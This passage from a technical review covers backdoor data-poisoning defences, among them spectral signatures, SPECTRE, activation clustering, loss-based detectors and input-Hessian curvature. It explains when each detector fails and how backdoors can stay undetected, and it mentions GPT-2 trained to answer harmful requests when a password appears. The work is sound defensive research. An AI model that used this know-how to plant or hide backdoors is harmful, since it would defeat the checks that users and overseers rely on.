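The experiments favoured the defence in a few ways. The defender knew how many poisons there were. Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last block because the method found the most poisons there on average, but a real defender couldn't make that comparison. They add that reruns gave similar results whenever the first network's ASR was about 90% or more, which is little evidence of how the defence performs against weaker attacks.

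The conference reviewers of Tran and colleagues raised several of the same problems. One noticed that the paper claims success with 250 poisons in one place but says elsewhere that 250 aren't enough for its two example triggers. Both statements fit the results, because the backdoor's strength varied so much between triggers. Two reviewers worried that when a class contains distinct subgroups, such as a class of mammals with bears, dogs and cats, the method might mistake a subgroup for poison.

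In the published paper, Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". They planted poisoned cars in it, and also labelled poisoned pets as cars. In each of 16 runs, the defence left at most 6 poisons, and the ASR after retraining was at most 0.3%. This is a mild test, because training a network to give cats and dogs the same label does little to keep their late representations apart, so merging the labels may add less variance than it seems to. One reviewer remained unconvinced after the rebuttal and still wanted tests with natural outliers, clearly separate subgroups and an attacker who tries to get around the defence.

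### Few poisons and a larger variance elsewhere

The method checks only one direction, v. If the poisons cause less variation along their direction than clean images have along another, v points along that other direction and the scores don't help identify the poisons.

Suppose the clean images have a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the clean and poisoned means, and 3 along a direction at right angles to it. Suppose also that the poisons have the same spread and that their mean lies 10 units away. The two groups then form separate clusters along the line between the means. The variance along that line is 1 + 100ε(1 − ε), which exceeds the variance of 9 in the other direction only if there are at least 481 poisons among 5,000 clean images. With 480, the defence ranks images along the wrong direction and finds poisons no better than chance. In practice the change is less abrupt,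 because the two directions are rarely exactly at right angles.

The same calculation applies to the singular values from the bird experiment. If the planes added 380 to the total variance of 473 along v, natural variation accounts for at most about 90. The poisons then have to add another 195 to exceed the variance of 285 that clean birds have in another direction. At the same separation, this takes at least 230 poisons. The corresponding number for cats is about 80. This is only a rough guide, because a network trained on fewer poisons may separate them less. Still, the worst result with 250 poisons, which left 57 of them in place, came from planes labelled "bird".

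In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) independently tested the method on CIFAR-10. They changed one pixel in images of trucks and labelled them "deer", used a similar network and again discarded 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons.

| Poisons added to 5,000 deer | ASR without defence | ASR after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% |
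| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% |

With 500 poisons the defence worked as well as it had in 2018, but with 250 it did nothing. With 125, the ASR was higher after the defence than before it. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean images, though some of it may be variation between training runs. The result for 250 is much worse than anything Tran and colleagues report. The 2018 tests included triggers with several pixels, which may have been easier to detect, but the retest shows that 250 poisons are near the limit of the method even on the dataset used to develop it.

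The attack needs fewer poisons than the defence does. About 64 poisons were too few to plant this backdoor, but between there and about 256 most attacks worked and the defence failed. Hayase and colleagues' explanation of the failure matches the calculation above. In their data, the direction that separates the poisons often has a much lower variance than the top eigenvector. Their own detector first estimates the covariance of the clean images and rescales the data to even out the variances.

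### Poisons that lie close to clean samples

A clean-label poison has the content of the target class, so its representation may be close to those of clean images. Hayase and colleagues tested the spectral defence against the adversarial-perturbation version of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. With 250 poisons, the defence found all of them. With 125, it found only one, although the backdoor still had an attack success rate of 84%. This sudden drop would be expected if the top eigenvector switched from the poisons' direction to a direction of natural variation.

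The defence did even worse against hidden-trigger poisons. Saha and colleagues tested it on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisons among 800 clean images of the target class. They told the defender which class was poisoned and discarded the 135 images with the highest scores. The defence found none of the poisons in eight pairs, and 8 and 55 of them in the other two.

Discarding 135 of the 900 images at random would remove 15 poisons on average, so in nine of the ten pairs the method did worse than chance. The poisons evidently lay near the middle of the class along v. Saha and colleagues report little separation between poisoned and clean images. Training also could not have created any, because the layers that produce the representation stayed frozen and the trigger never appeared in the training set.

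### Signals that do not lie along one direction

Poisons may also differ from clean samples in several directions, none of which has the largest variance. This matters for models of program code, where a trigger can be code that varies between samples. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the defence on models that summarise Python functions. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of 100%, even with 1% of the training set poisoned.

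At that poison fraction, versions of the defence that used one, two or three eigenvectors left an average ASR of 98%, while versions that used between 10 and 50 left 11%. At 5% and 10% of the training set the pattern reversed slightly, but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the averages, and the ASR after the defence was above 75% either way. Le and colleagues found a better setting than the usual one for six of nine attacks. In one case it cut the ASR from 100% to 4%. But they identified the best setting by measuring the ASR after retraining, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

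Poisons without a trigger can be even harder to detect. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) poisoned code generators by replacing secure code with insecure code that does the same job, leaving the written task descriptions unchanged. The spectral method did best with 20% of the training set poisoned, when half of the samples it flagged were poisons and it flagged a quarter of all the poisons. At the same poison fraction, only 3% of the samples it flagged for CodeBERT, an older model, were poisons, which is far worse than picking samples at random. The training sets had only about 1,200 samples, so these results are weak evidence about large ones, but they show that the method depends on the poisons sharing a feature that the network has learned to represent.

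### Not knowing how many poisons there are

The algorithm discards a fixed number of samples without testing whether the data are poisoned. In Improta's tests on clean training sets, it flagged about 10% of the samples. Le and colleagues call it impractical to assume that the defender knows the poison fraction.

Overestimating the number of poisons makes the defender discard more clean data from every class. A CIFAR-10 defender who allows for 500 poisons in any class discards 750 images from each of the ten. At most 500 of these 7,500 images are poisons, so at least 7,000 are clean, which is 14% of the clean training set. If the data were never poisoned, all 7,500 are clean. This loss did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it could matter more in datasets with smaller classes. In a dataset with a hundred classes of 500 images, the same allowance would require discarding 750 images per class,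 more than an unpoisoned class contains. The defence also removes the images least like the rest of their class, because they score highest, so a rare but legitimate kind of image could lose most of its examples.

The defence leaves poisons behind if the defender underestimates how many there are. If the defender allows for 100 poisons and there are 500, the method discards 150 images from the poisoned class, so even a perfect ranking leaves 350 poisons. Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 dirty-label poisons to plant a backdoor on the same dataset.

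The method also assumes that poisons are a minority in their class. Along the line between the clean and poison means, the clean images lie at an average distance of εL from the class mean and the poisons at (1 − ε)L. When half of the class is poisoned, these distances are equal and the scores no longer separate the groups. Above half, the clean images lie farther from the class mean, so the defence discards them first. Poisons are unlikely to reach half of a class of 5,000 images, but they could in a dataset with many small classes.

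Tran and colleagues argued that spectral signatures are an obstacle to backdoor attacks, because an undetectable attack would have to keep the signature from forming during training. Their tests support this for dirty-label attacks with several hundred poisons in a class. They did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and chooses poisons to avoid it, although their threat model assumes a well-informed attacker.

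## Later spectral detectors and comparative tests

The 2018 method ranks the samples of a class along the direction in which they vary most, so it misses poisons whenever that direction reflects variation among clean images instead of the difference between clean and poisoned ones. SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes this natural variation before looking for outliers.

### How SPECTRE works

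Like the 2018 method, SPECTRE starts with a network trained on the suspect data and that network's learned representations of one class. It then takes five steps.

1. Keep only the k directions in which the representations vary most.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples, although the data also contain poisons.
3. Replace each representation h with Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂), so that the clean samples have a variance of about 1 in every direction. This is called whitening.
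4. Give each sample an outlier score that combines several directions.
5. Discard the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as there are poisons, and train a new network on the rest.

In the previous section's example, the poisons lay 10 units from the clean images along a line where clean images had a standard deviation of 1. Because the clean images had a standard deviation of 3 in another direction, the 2018 method missed the poisons unless there were at least 481 among 5,000 clean images. If the defender knew the clean covariance exactly, whitening would reduce the standard deviation of 3 to 1 and leave the poisons 10 units away, so only sampling noise could hide them. In 50 dimensions, this noise raises the largest variance of 5,000 clean samples to about 1.2, so roughly ten poisons would be enough to turn the top eigenvector towards them.

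In practice the defender doesn't know which samples are clean, and the poisons inflate the variance in their own direction. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator that assumes the clean samples follow a Gaussian distribution. The covariance of a Gaussian determines the variance of any quadratic function of the data. The estimator finds the quadratic function whose variance most exceeds the expected value, discards the samples with the most extreme values of that function, and repeats this until no function's variance is much higher than expected.

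A theorem guarantees that this estimate is accurate given on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the length of a representation and ε is the poisoned share. For CIFAR-10 representations of 4,096 numbers and a class of 5,500 samples, 500 of them poisoned, that is about two billion samples. SPECTRE therefore reduces the dimension first. Even with k = 50 dimensions, the formula gives about 300,000 samples, so the theorem motivates the method but probably doesn't apply to it.

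No single value of k worked for every attack. With k = 20, SPECTRE removed 77% of the poisons on average but none in the worst case. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each one it runs the detector, whitens all the samples using the covariance of those it kept, and computes the average outlier score. If it discarded the right samples, the poisons lie far from the rest after whitening and raise the average. With the k that gave the highest average, SPECTRE removed 98% of the poisons on average and 87% in the worst case. It also uses this score to identify the class the attacker chose, and was correct for every attack with an ASR above 33%.

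The outlier score of a whitened sample z is

score(z) = zᵀQz / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, poisons included, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions along which the samples vary more. If the variance is 9 in one direction, 5 in another and 1 in the rest, the weights are about 55, 7.4 and 1. The quantum entropy score takes its name from an optimisation problem that Q solves.

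With α = 0 the score depends only on a sample's distance from the mean, and with a very large α it depends only on the top eigenvector, as in the 2018 method. Both extremes can fail. Using only the top eigenvector missed 118 of 500 poisons that carried a one-pixel trigger. Those poisons were spread over several directions, and the top eigenvector was 36 degrees from the line between the two means. Using only distance missed 22 of 62 poisons in another attack, where most directions contained no information about the poisons. With α = 4, SPECTRE missed none of the 500 and five of the 62.

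### Results at small poison counts

Hayase and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with trucks labelled "deer". The trigger was either one changed pixel or a pattern of faint stripes.

| Trigger | Poisons | Removed by the 2018 method | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR without defence | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 249 | 89.0% | 0.1% |
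| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 122 | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 62 | 0 | 59 | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 500 | 19 | 493 | 97.5% | 0.4% |
| Stripes | 125 | 0 | 123 | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 62 | 0 | 62 | 74.4% | 0.1% |

SPECTRE failed only with 15 poisons, too few to plant either backdoor. The 2018 method can also fail when there are many poisons. It removed 19 of 500 striped-trigger poisons, leaving an attack success rate of 97.6%.

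SPECTRE also removed all of Turner and colleagues' clean-label poisons in every test where ASR exceeded 10%. In one test, 62 poisons made by adversarial perturbation gave an ASR of 86%. SPECTRE removed all 62, and the 2018 method removed none. However, these poisons carried a visible black-and-white patch in all four corners, which gives the network an obvious feature to learn. Hayase and colleagues did not test SPECTRE on hidden-trigger poisons, which the 2018 method mostly missed, and they call its performance on them an open question.

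The defender also needs an estimate of the poison count, although the exact number of examples discarded mattered little once it exceeded the number of poisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between results mean little.

The choice of classes matters more. On nine other pairs of classes, with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 118 poisons in runs with 125 and at least 493 in runs with 500. When the trigger varied from one poison to another, SPECTRE left an ASR above 10% in six of 18 runs. In the worst run, with dogs labelled "cat", it removed one of 125 poisons and left an ASR of 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges poisoned and clean images in an earlier layer than the one the detector examines.

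### Why the whitening has to be robust

Hayase and colleagues also ran SPECTRE without whitening, and with whitening based on the ordinary covariance of all the samples. Of 125 one-pixel poisons, SPECTRE removed none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. Of 250 striped poisons, it removed 2, 105 and 248 respectively.

Ordinary whitening gives the mixture of clean and poisoned samples a variance of 1 in every direction, including the direction that separates the poisons, so the detector can only use each sample's distance from the mean. Robust whitening scales the data by the clean samples' variance, so the extra variance from the poisons remains.

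A filter that ranks samples badly can increase the poisoned share of a class. In the one-pixel test with 125 poisons, the 2018 method discarded about 188 images, all of them clean, which raised the poisoned share from 2.44% to 2.53%. This increase is too small to explain much of the jump in ASR after that defence. SPECTRE's filter has some theoretical support. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) prove, in a simplified setting, that combining this filter with stopping training early prevents the model from learning the backdoor. They describe this as the first theoretical justification for defences based on robust covariance.

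Wang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a central server combines the updates. The server never has the raw data, so it filters participants instead of samples. They trained a handwriting classifier for 12,000 rounds under each of several defences, with 3% of participants malicious. Every defence missed a few poisoned updates per round, and the attack success rate eventually approached 100%, though SPECTRE delayed this the longest. A filter that is good enough for one training run may not protect a model that keeps training indefinitely.

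### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, another method from 2018, divides each class's representations into two clusters. The defender then has to decide which cluster, if either, is poisoned, using measures such as how cleanly the clusters separate. The method does not require clean data or knowledge of how many examples are poisoned.

The usual clustering algorithm, 2-means, chooses the split that leaves the samples closest to their cluster centres. If there are few poisons, splitting the clean images in half along their widest direction reduces these distances more than separating the poisons does. In the example above, with a standard deviation of 3 in the widest direction, separating the poisons becomes the better split at about 325 poisons, compared with the 481 needed for the top eigenvector.

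Hayase and colleagues helped this method by specifying which cluster contained the larger share of poisons. Even with this help, it removed only 375 of 500 one-pixel poisons, 54 of 250 and 11 of 125. On clean-label poisons made by adversarial perturbation, it removed 140 of 250 and 17 of 125.

Other researchers got more favourable results. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, compared several detectors with their own method, confusion training (CT). CT trains a network on the suspect data and randomly labelled clean images. The random labels prevent the network from learning the ordinary classes, so the samples whose labels it still fits are probably poisons. The table gives the ASR after each defence.

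| Trigger | No defence | Spectral signatures (2018) | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Blended picture | 93.5% | 7.3% | 31.2% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Trojan pattern | 99.9% | 99.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The 2018 method stopped two of the attacks but had no effect on the third, which activation clustering stopped. Clustering can succeed where the 2018 method fails if the poisons form a distinct cluster but don't determine the direction of largest variance, as in the example with 325 to 481 poisons. Activation clustering was unreliable on the blended trigger, where the attack success rate after the defence had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across runs.

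Qi and colleagues also ran the defences on a training set with no poison. Clean accuracy was 94.1% without a defence, 91.3% after the 2018 method and 92.0% after SPECTRE. CT and activation clustering reduced accuracy by similar amounts. A defender who filters every dataset therefore loses accuracy even when the data are clean, as most datasets probably are.

### Detectors that use the training loss

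A trained network's representations reflect only the end of training. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced TellTale, which instead records every sample's loss after each pass over the data.

A simple rule based on these losses doesn't work, because attacks affect them differently. In CIFAR-10 tests, dirty-label poisons that worked on every source class had lower losses than clean images, while clean-label poisons made with Narcissus had higher losses. For backdoors that work only on triggered images from one chosen class, the losses of the poisons and the clean images overlapped.

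TellTale therefore treats a sample's losses as a signal over time. It discards the losses from before training settles because the later fluctuations separate the groups better. It then compresses each signal with a small neural network and applies a Fourier transform, which expresses the signal as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Finally, it groups the results with a clustering algorithm that doesn't assume a fixed number of clusters. When Gao and colleagues instead used 2-means, which always forms two clusters, TellTale flagged 51% of the samples in an unpoisoned dataset.

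The other steps matter too. Without the compression, TellTale found 85% of the poisons and flagged 35% of the clean images. Without the Fourier transform, it found 83% and flagged 40%.

Gao and colleagues say in their abstract that TellTale detected at least 95.52% of poisons in all their tests, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.61%. Some of their results, though still good, fall outside these bounds. TellTale found 94.65% of the poisons in a set of spoken digits, and its false-positive rate was 0.75% on ImageNet and 1.24% on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

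The hardest clean-label test used Narcissus to poison 25 images, or 0.05% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the attack had an ASR of 98%. TellTale found 24 of the 25 poisons (96%) and flagged about 305 clean images (0.61%). More than nine in ten of the flagged images were clean, though losing 305 images out of 50,000 is a small loss. With only 25 poisons, each one found or missed changes the detection rate by four percentage points. Gao and colleagues measured only detection, not the ASR of a network retrained on the remaining data, so their results don't show whether the missed poisons could still plant a backdoor.

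TellTale was compared with CT and ASSET, a detector from 2023 that needs some clean data. ASSET first trains a network to have a low loss on the clean data, then raises its loss on the whole suspect set. The two steps roughly cancel for clean images, so the poisons end up with a high loss. In the Narcissus test, ASSET found 91% of the poisons and flagged 1.5% of the clean images, while CT found 12% and flagged 8.3%. On an unpoisoned dataset, ASSET flagged 37% of the images and CT flagged 6.6%.

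These figures for ASSET and CT come from the developers of a competing method, who may have tuned their own detector more carefully. The same caution applies to the tests by Hayase and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues. In all three comparisons, each group's own detector did best overall.

The next table compares the detectors' results and requirements. The first three rows come from tests by Hayase and colleagues, and the last three from tests by Gao and colleagues. The dirty-label figures in the last three rows are for backdoors that work on only one source class, which are harder to detect. All six detectors require training at least one network on the suspect data.

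| Detector | Dirty-label poisons found | Clean-label poisons found | Found at a low count | Clean data needed | Poison count needed | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures (2018) | 471 of 500 | 1 of 125 | 0 of 62 (dirty-label) | No | Yes | Ordinary full run |
| Activation clustering | 375 of 500 | 17 of 125 | 2 of 62 (dirty-label) | No | No | Ordinary full run |
| SPECTRE | 500 of 500 | 125 of 125 | 59 of 62 (dirty-label) | No | Yes | Ordinary full run |
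| CT | 97% | Tested only at a low count | 12% of 25 (clean-label) | Yes | Partly | Special procedure |
| ASSET | 73% | Tested only at a low count | 91% of 25 (clean-label) | Yes | No | Special procedure |
| TellTale | 98% | Tested only at a low count | 96% of 25 (clean-label) | No | No | Full run, recording every sample's loss |

Gao and colleagues list SPECTRE as needing clean data, but Hayase and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender has none.

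As Gao and colleagues recount, Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that poisons designed to evade detectors can greatly reduce the separation between poisoned and clean representations. In a test with such poisons, TellTale found 95% of them and flagged 2.0% of the clean images. CT found 93% and flagged 4.9%, and ASSET found 65% and flagged 25%. Those poisons targeted detectors that use representations, so the test doesn't show how well TellTale would work against an attacker who targets the loss signal.

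Most of these tests also use one attack at a time. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, point out that data scraped from the internet may contain poisons from several attackers. They planted several backdoors in one model without greatly reducing its clean accuracy. Their detector, BaDLoss, also follows each sample's loss during training, but compares the losses with those of a few samples known to be clean. The further a sample's losses are from those of its nearest clean neighbours, the more suspicious the sample is.

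### Choosing settings on code models

How well spectral signatures work also depends on settings the defender chooses. Le and colleagues, who were not promoting a rival detector, measured how much these choices matter for models that summarise Python functions. The default in earlier work on code is to score samples with ten eigenvectors and discard 1.5 times as many samples as there are poisons. Le and colleagues compared this default with 28 combinations of the number of eigenvectors, the model that supplies the representations, and the share of samples discarded.

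The tests used three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is always the same piece of code, a grammatical trigger is generated at random from a set of rules, and an adaptive trigger depends on the surrounding program. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) after the default setting, then after the best one.

| Trigger | 1% of the training set poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
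| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Grammatical | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The default was as good as any other setting when 1% of the data was poisoned, but it left an ASR of at least 98% in four of the six attacks with more poison. Le and colleagues report that the best settings lowered ASR by an average of 42 percentage points in the six cases where the default was suboptimal, although in one of those cases ASR was 0% with both the default and the best setting. The average reduction over all nine attacks was 28 points.

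No setting worked best in every case. Discarding 15% of the samples left an average ASR of 67%, compared with 78% when discarding 10%. Representations from CodeBERT worked better against fixed and grammatical triggers, while those from CodeT5, another code model, worked better against adaptive ones. The uncertainty in several of these averages was larger than the differences between them.

Researchers often choose a detector's settings by recall, the share of poisons that it removes, because this avoids retraining a model for every setting. Le and colleagues found that recall was a poor guide to the defence's actual success, with a rank correlation of 0.31 overall and close to zero when 5% or 10% of the data was poisoned. The share of remaining samples that are clean had a correlation of 0.76. This measure accounts for the clean samples that the detector discards as well as the poisons that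 it misses. But both measures require knowing which samples are poisoned, so they can be used in simulated attacks but not by a defender with a suspect dataset.

Le and colleagues also tried their recommended settings on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion weights, with 1% of the training set poisoned. Using 50 eigenvectors instead of 10 reduced the ASR from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one, but the ASR stayed at 100% for the fixed trigger. These round percentages suggest that each was measured on a small number of test samples. After the failed defence against the fixed trigger, more than 99.9% of the remaining training samples were clean, but the few remaining poisons were enough to keep the backdoor.

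## Backdoors that leave almost no curvature in the input Hessian

The detectors described so far search a training set for poisoned samples. A defender can also examine the trained model by measuring how its loss responds to small changes in an input. A backdoor makes the model very sensitive to the trigger, which might reveal the backdoor. Granziol argues in a 2026 ICML paper that some backdoors can be detected this way, while others change predictions just as much but leave almost no trace in these measurements.

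The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, has 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image. If an input moves a short distance t along a unit direction v, the loss changes by about

t(v·∇L) + ½t² vᵀHv,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input and H is the input Hessian. An eigenvector of H with a large eigenvalue is a direction along which the loss curves steeply. Granziol and Flynn reason that a trigger should create such a direction. If the gradient at a clean image is close to zero, the curvature has to account for the whole effect of the trigger. A trigger of length t that raises the loss by δL then needs an eigenvalue of 2δL/t², provided it lies along an eigenvector, and that eigenvector should look like the trigger.

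The more familiar Hessian, taken with respect to the weights, is a poor detector of backdoors. For linear regression, it is the unnormalised covariance of the inputs, which does not depend on the labels and barely changes when a few images carry a faint trigger. The input Hessian for the same model is wwᵀ, where w is the weight vector, so it includes any weight the model puts on the trigger.

They tested this with logistic regression on MNIST. They put a small cross in the corner of 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and relabelled those images "0". Clean accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 88.2% without poison, and the trigger worked on 79.8% of the images that both models classified correctly without it. The top eigenvector of the input Hessian clearly showed the cross. The second eigenvector looked just like the top eigenvector of the unpoisoned model.

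### The spike from a cluster of poisons

For the squared loss L = ½(f(x) − y)², the input Hessian is

H = ∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

The matrix ∇f ∇fᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖∇f‖², and its eigenvector is the direction of the gradient. This eigenvalue is the spike that Granziol studies.

He uses the cluster model from the section on kernel regression, in which m poisons are near-copies of one point ζ with label +1, and clean points have a negligible effect at the triggered test input x₀. The total weight of the cluster, its gain, is S = m/(c + km). Around x₀, the cluster adds S·k(x, ζ) to the prediction, so

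shift = S·k(x₀, ζ) and spike = S²·‖∇k(x₀, ζ)‖².

Eliminating S gives the law

spike = R · shift², with R = ‖∇k(x₀, ζ)‖² / k(x₀, ζ)².

The factor R depends only on the kernel and on the positions of the two points. For a given R, an attack with a tenth of the shift has a hundredth of the spike. Unpoisoned models have curvature too, so the spike stands out only when it exceeds this background, which requires

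shift² > background / R.

### The near-clone regime

For the exponential kernel, the gradient of k(x, ζ) at x₀ is −(x₀ − ζ)k(x₀, ζ)/ℓ². If r is the distance between x₀ and ζ, then

R = r²/ℓ⁴.

With ℓ = 1 and a gain of 0.8, which forty poisons produce when c = 10, the results are as follows.

| Distance r from the trigger point to the poisons | Shift in the prediction | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.047 |
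| 1 | 0.49 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.0063 |

Moving the trigger point from r = 1 to r = 0.1 makes the attack stronger and its spike 37 times smaller. The cluster's contribution to the prediction peaks at ζ, where its slope is zero, and is steepest one length scale away. A triggered input close to the poisons therefore gets almost the full contribution, but the slope there is nearly zero.

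Granziol calls the case where r is much smaller than ℓ the near-clone regime. Suppose the background curvature is 0.1. At r = 1, the spike stands out once the shift exceeds 0.32. At r = 0.1, the shift would have to exceed 3.2, but in this model it can never exceed 1, so the spike stays hidden however many poisons are added.

A linear kernel has gradient ζ everywhere, so it has no peak where the gradient vanishes, and the cluster adds a linear term with the same slope at every input. For a poison of length 1 and a triggered input identical to it, a gain of 0.8 gives a shift of 0.80 and a spike of 0.64, about a hundred times the spike of the exponential kernel at r = 0.1. With this kernel, the attacker can't increase the shift without increasing the slope.

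*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports a similar result for simple classifiers, including support vector machines with linear and exponential kernels. More flexible classifiers learned a backdoor with little change in complexity, while less flexible ones had to become more complex. Complexity here describes the whole classifier rather than its curvature at one point, so the result supports the general contrast but not the formula.

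### Tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Granziol trained 110-layer residual networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. He used a small L shape as the trigger and added it to images from any class except the target. He varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 3% of the images outside the target class, or at most 2.7% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

He ran the attack once for each of the two defenders he studies. He poisoned a newly chosen set of images on each training pass for the defender with only clean data, and the same images throughout for the defender with the poisoned data. In both versions, he averaged the input Hessian over a dataset and measured the overlap between its top eigenvector and the trigger as the squared cosine of the angle between them. This overlap is 1 if they match and averages about 0.0003 if they are unrelated.

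On both datasets, the attack success rate (ASR) rose at smaller poison fractions than the overlap did, so there was a range in which the backdoor worked but was not visible in the top eigenvector. Granziol and Flynn had seen the same lag when they lowered the poison fraction. On CIFAR-10, the outlying eigenvalue and the image of the trigger disappeared well before the ASR fell. The same happened on ImageNet at poison fractions about 30 times smaller. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images, so the trigger may have disappeared at a similar number of poisons.

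The overlap did not always keep rising with the poison fraction. When the poisoned images were fixed, it sometimes collapsed at higher fractions while the ASR stayed high, which Granziol found was because the trigger had moved to a lower eigenvector. In his CIFAR-10 figures, the eigenvector with the largest overlap was the first at poison fractions of 1% and 3%, but the second at 2%, with overlaps between 0.38 and 0.50. With a gradient penalty, which makes the model less sensitive to its input, the trigger lay mostly in the third eigenvector at 0.8%, the second at 0.9% and 1%, and the first at 2%. A defender who checks only the top eigenvector can miss a trigger that is clearly visible in the next one, much as the 2018 spectral defence misses poisons that lie along a direction of smaller variance.

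Computing these overlaps requires knowing the trigger. A real defender wouldn't know it and would have to notice something suspicious in the eigenvectors, which may be easy for a white L on an otherwise noisy picture. With data augmentation, the L still appeared in the top eigenvector at high enough poison fractions, but not always where the attacker had put it.

A trigger that people find hard to notice can still show up in the Hessian. Granziol also tried one that slightly warps the whole image, and the top eigenvector showed a grid pattern even when only 0.1% of the images outside the target class were poisoned. He describes this comparison as anecdotal.

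In text, a trigger can be present in the top eigenvector and still be hard to find. Granziol and Flynn trained GPT-2 to answer harmful requests only when the prompt contained a password. In the clean model's top eigenvector, the password's tokens ranked between about 30,000th and 49,000th in the vocabulary. In the poisoned model they ranked between 57th and 97th. However, the top-ranked token had a magnitude about 40 times that of any password token, and a defender reading down the list would pass dozens of other tokens before reaching the trigger.

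The lag agrees with the theory, but it has other possible causes besides the near-clone regime. The spike grows with the square of the shift under any kernel, so it is slow to appear when the shift is small. The experiments also average the curvature over thousands of images, few or none of which carry the trigger, while the theorem concerns the curvature at one triggered input. If the curvature due to the backdoor is concentrated near triggered images, averaging dilutes it, most of all at small poison fractions. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the curvature at individual triggered images.

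### Where triggered images lie in feature space

The near-clone regime requires triggered images to be close together relative to the kernel's length scale. Photographs with the same trigger are not close together in pixel space, so Granziol looks for closeness in learned representations. He expects to find it there because of neural collapse, in which the last-layer representations of each class tend to gather around the class mean when a network trains until it fits nearly all its training labels. Poisons carry the target label, so training should pull their representations towards the target class mean too.

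He measured this on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images outside the target class poisoned (0.9% of the whole training set). Without the trigger, the mean representations of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the mean of the clean target class. The trigger reduced these distances to 1.1–1.8 units and shrank the spread of each class to between 0.4 and 0.9 of its clean value.

This is good evidence that something like clustering happens, but it doesn't show that r is much smaller than ℓ. The distances are from triggered images to the clean target mean, while r is the distance from a triggered test image to the poisons, and a trained network has no known length scale to compare them with. The triggered groups had a spread of 0.9 to 1.7 units, compared with 1.8 to 2.6 for clean classes. If the length scale were about as large as the spread of a clean class, r would be about half of ℓ.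 In the worked example with ℓ = 1, the spike at that ratio was half its largest value rather than a thirty-seventh of it.

### Clean images close to the trigger point

As the section on kernel regression explained, we can't neglect clean points close to the poisons when applying the theorem. With a kernel that compares pixels, a trigger that barely changes an image puts the poisons close to clean points. If the poison cluster acted alone, it would shift the prediction on the original image almost as much as on the triggered one, and the model would misclassify clean images too. Clean training points have to counteract this shift, which changes the slope of the prediction nearby.

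In a variation on that section's toy example, one clean training point has label −1, and the poisons, all at a single point, have label +1. The kernel is exponential with ℓ = 1. The triggered input coincides with the poisons, so r = 0 and the spike law gives a spike of exactly zero. Solving the equations with the clean point included gives a nonzero spike.

| Distance from the clean point to the poisons | Exact spike, no penalty | Exact spike, c = 0.1 and forty poisons |
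|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 398 | 3.1 |

As before, the prediction rises steeply between two close points with opposite labels, and it is still rising at the poisons. The law is accurate only when the trigger moves an input by several length scales. The near-clone regime therefore requires a trigger that moves images far from their originals but leaves the triggered images close to each other.

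Pixels have the opposite geometry, since triggers are small and photographs differ a lot. Learned representations fit better, because the trigger moves an image by several units into a compact group near images with the same label. But the input Hessian still measures changes in pixels. In Granziol's formula for this case, the kernel's gradient is the difference between two representations multiplied by the network's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the representation changes with the pixels. A few pixels can move the representation most of the way between two classes, so the Jacobian must be large somewhere along the trigger direction. If it is also large at the triggered image, which Granziol doesn't measure, a short distance in feature space can still produce a steep slope in pixels.

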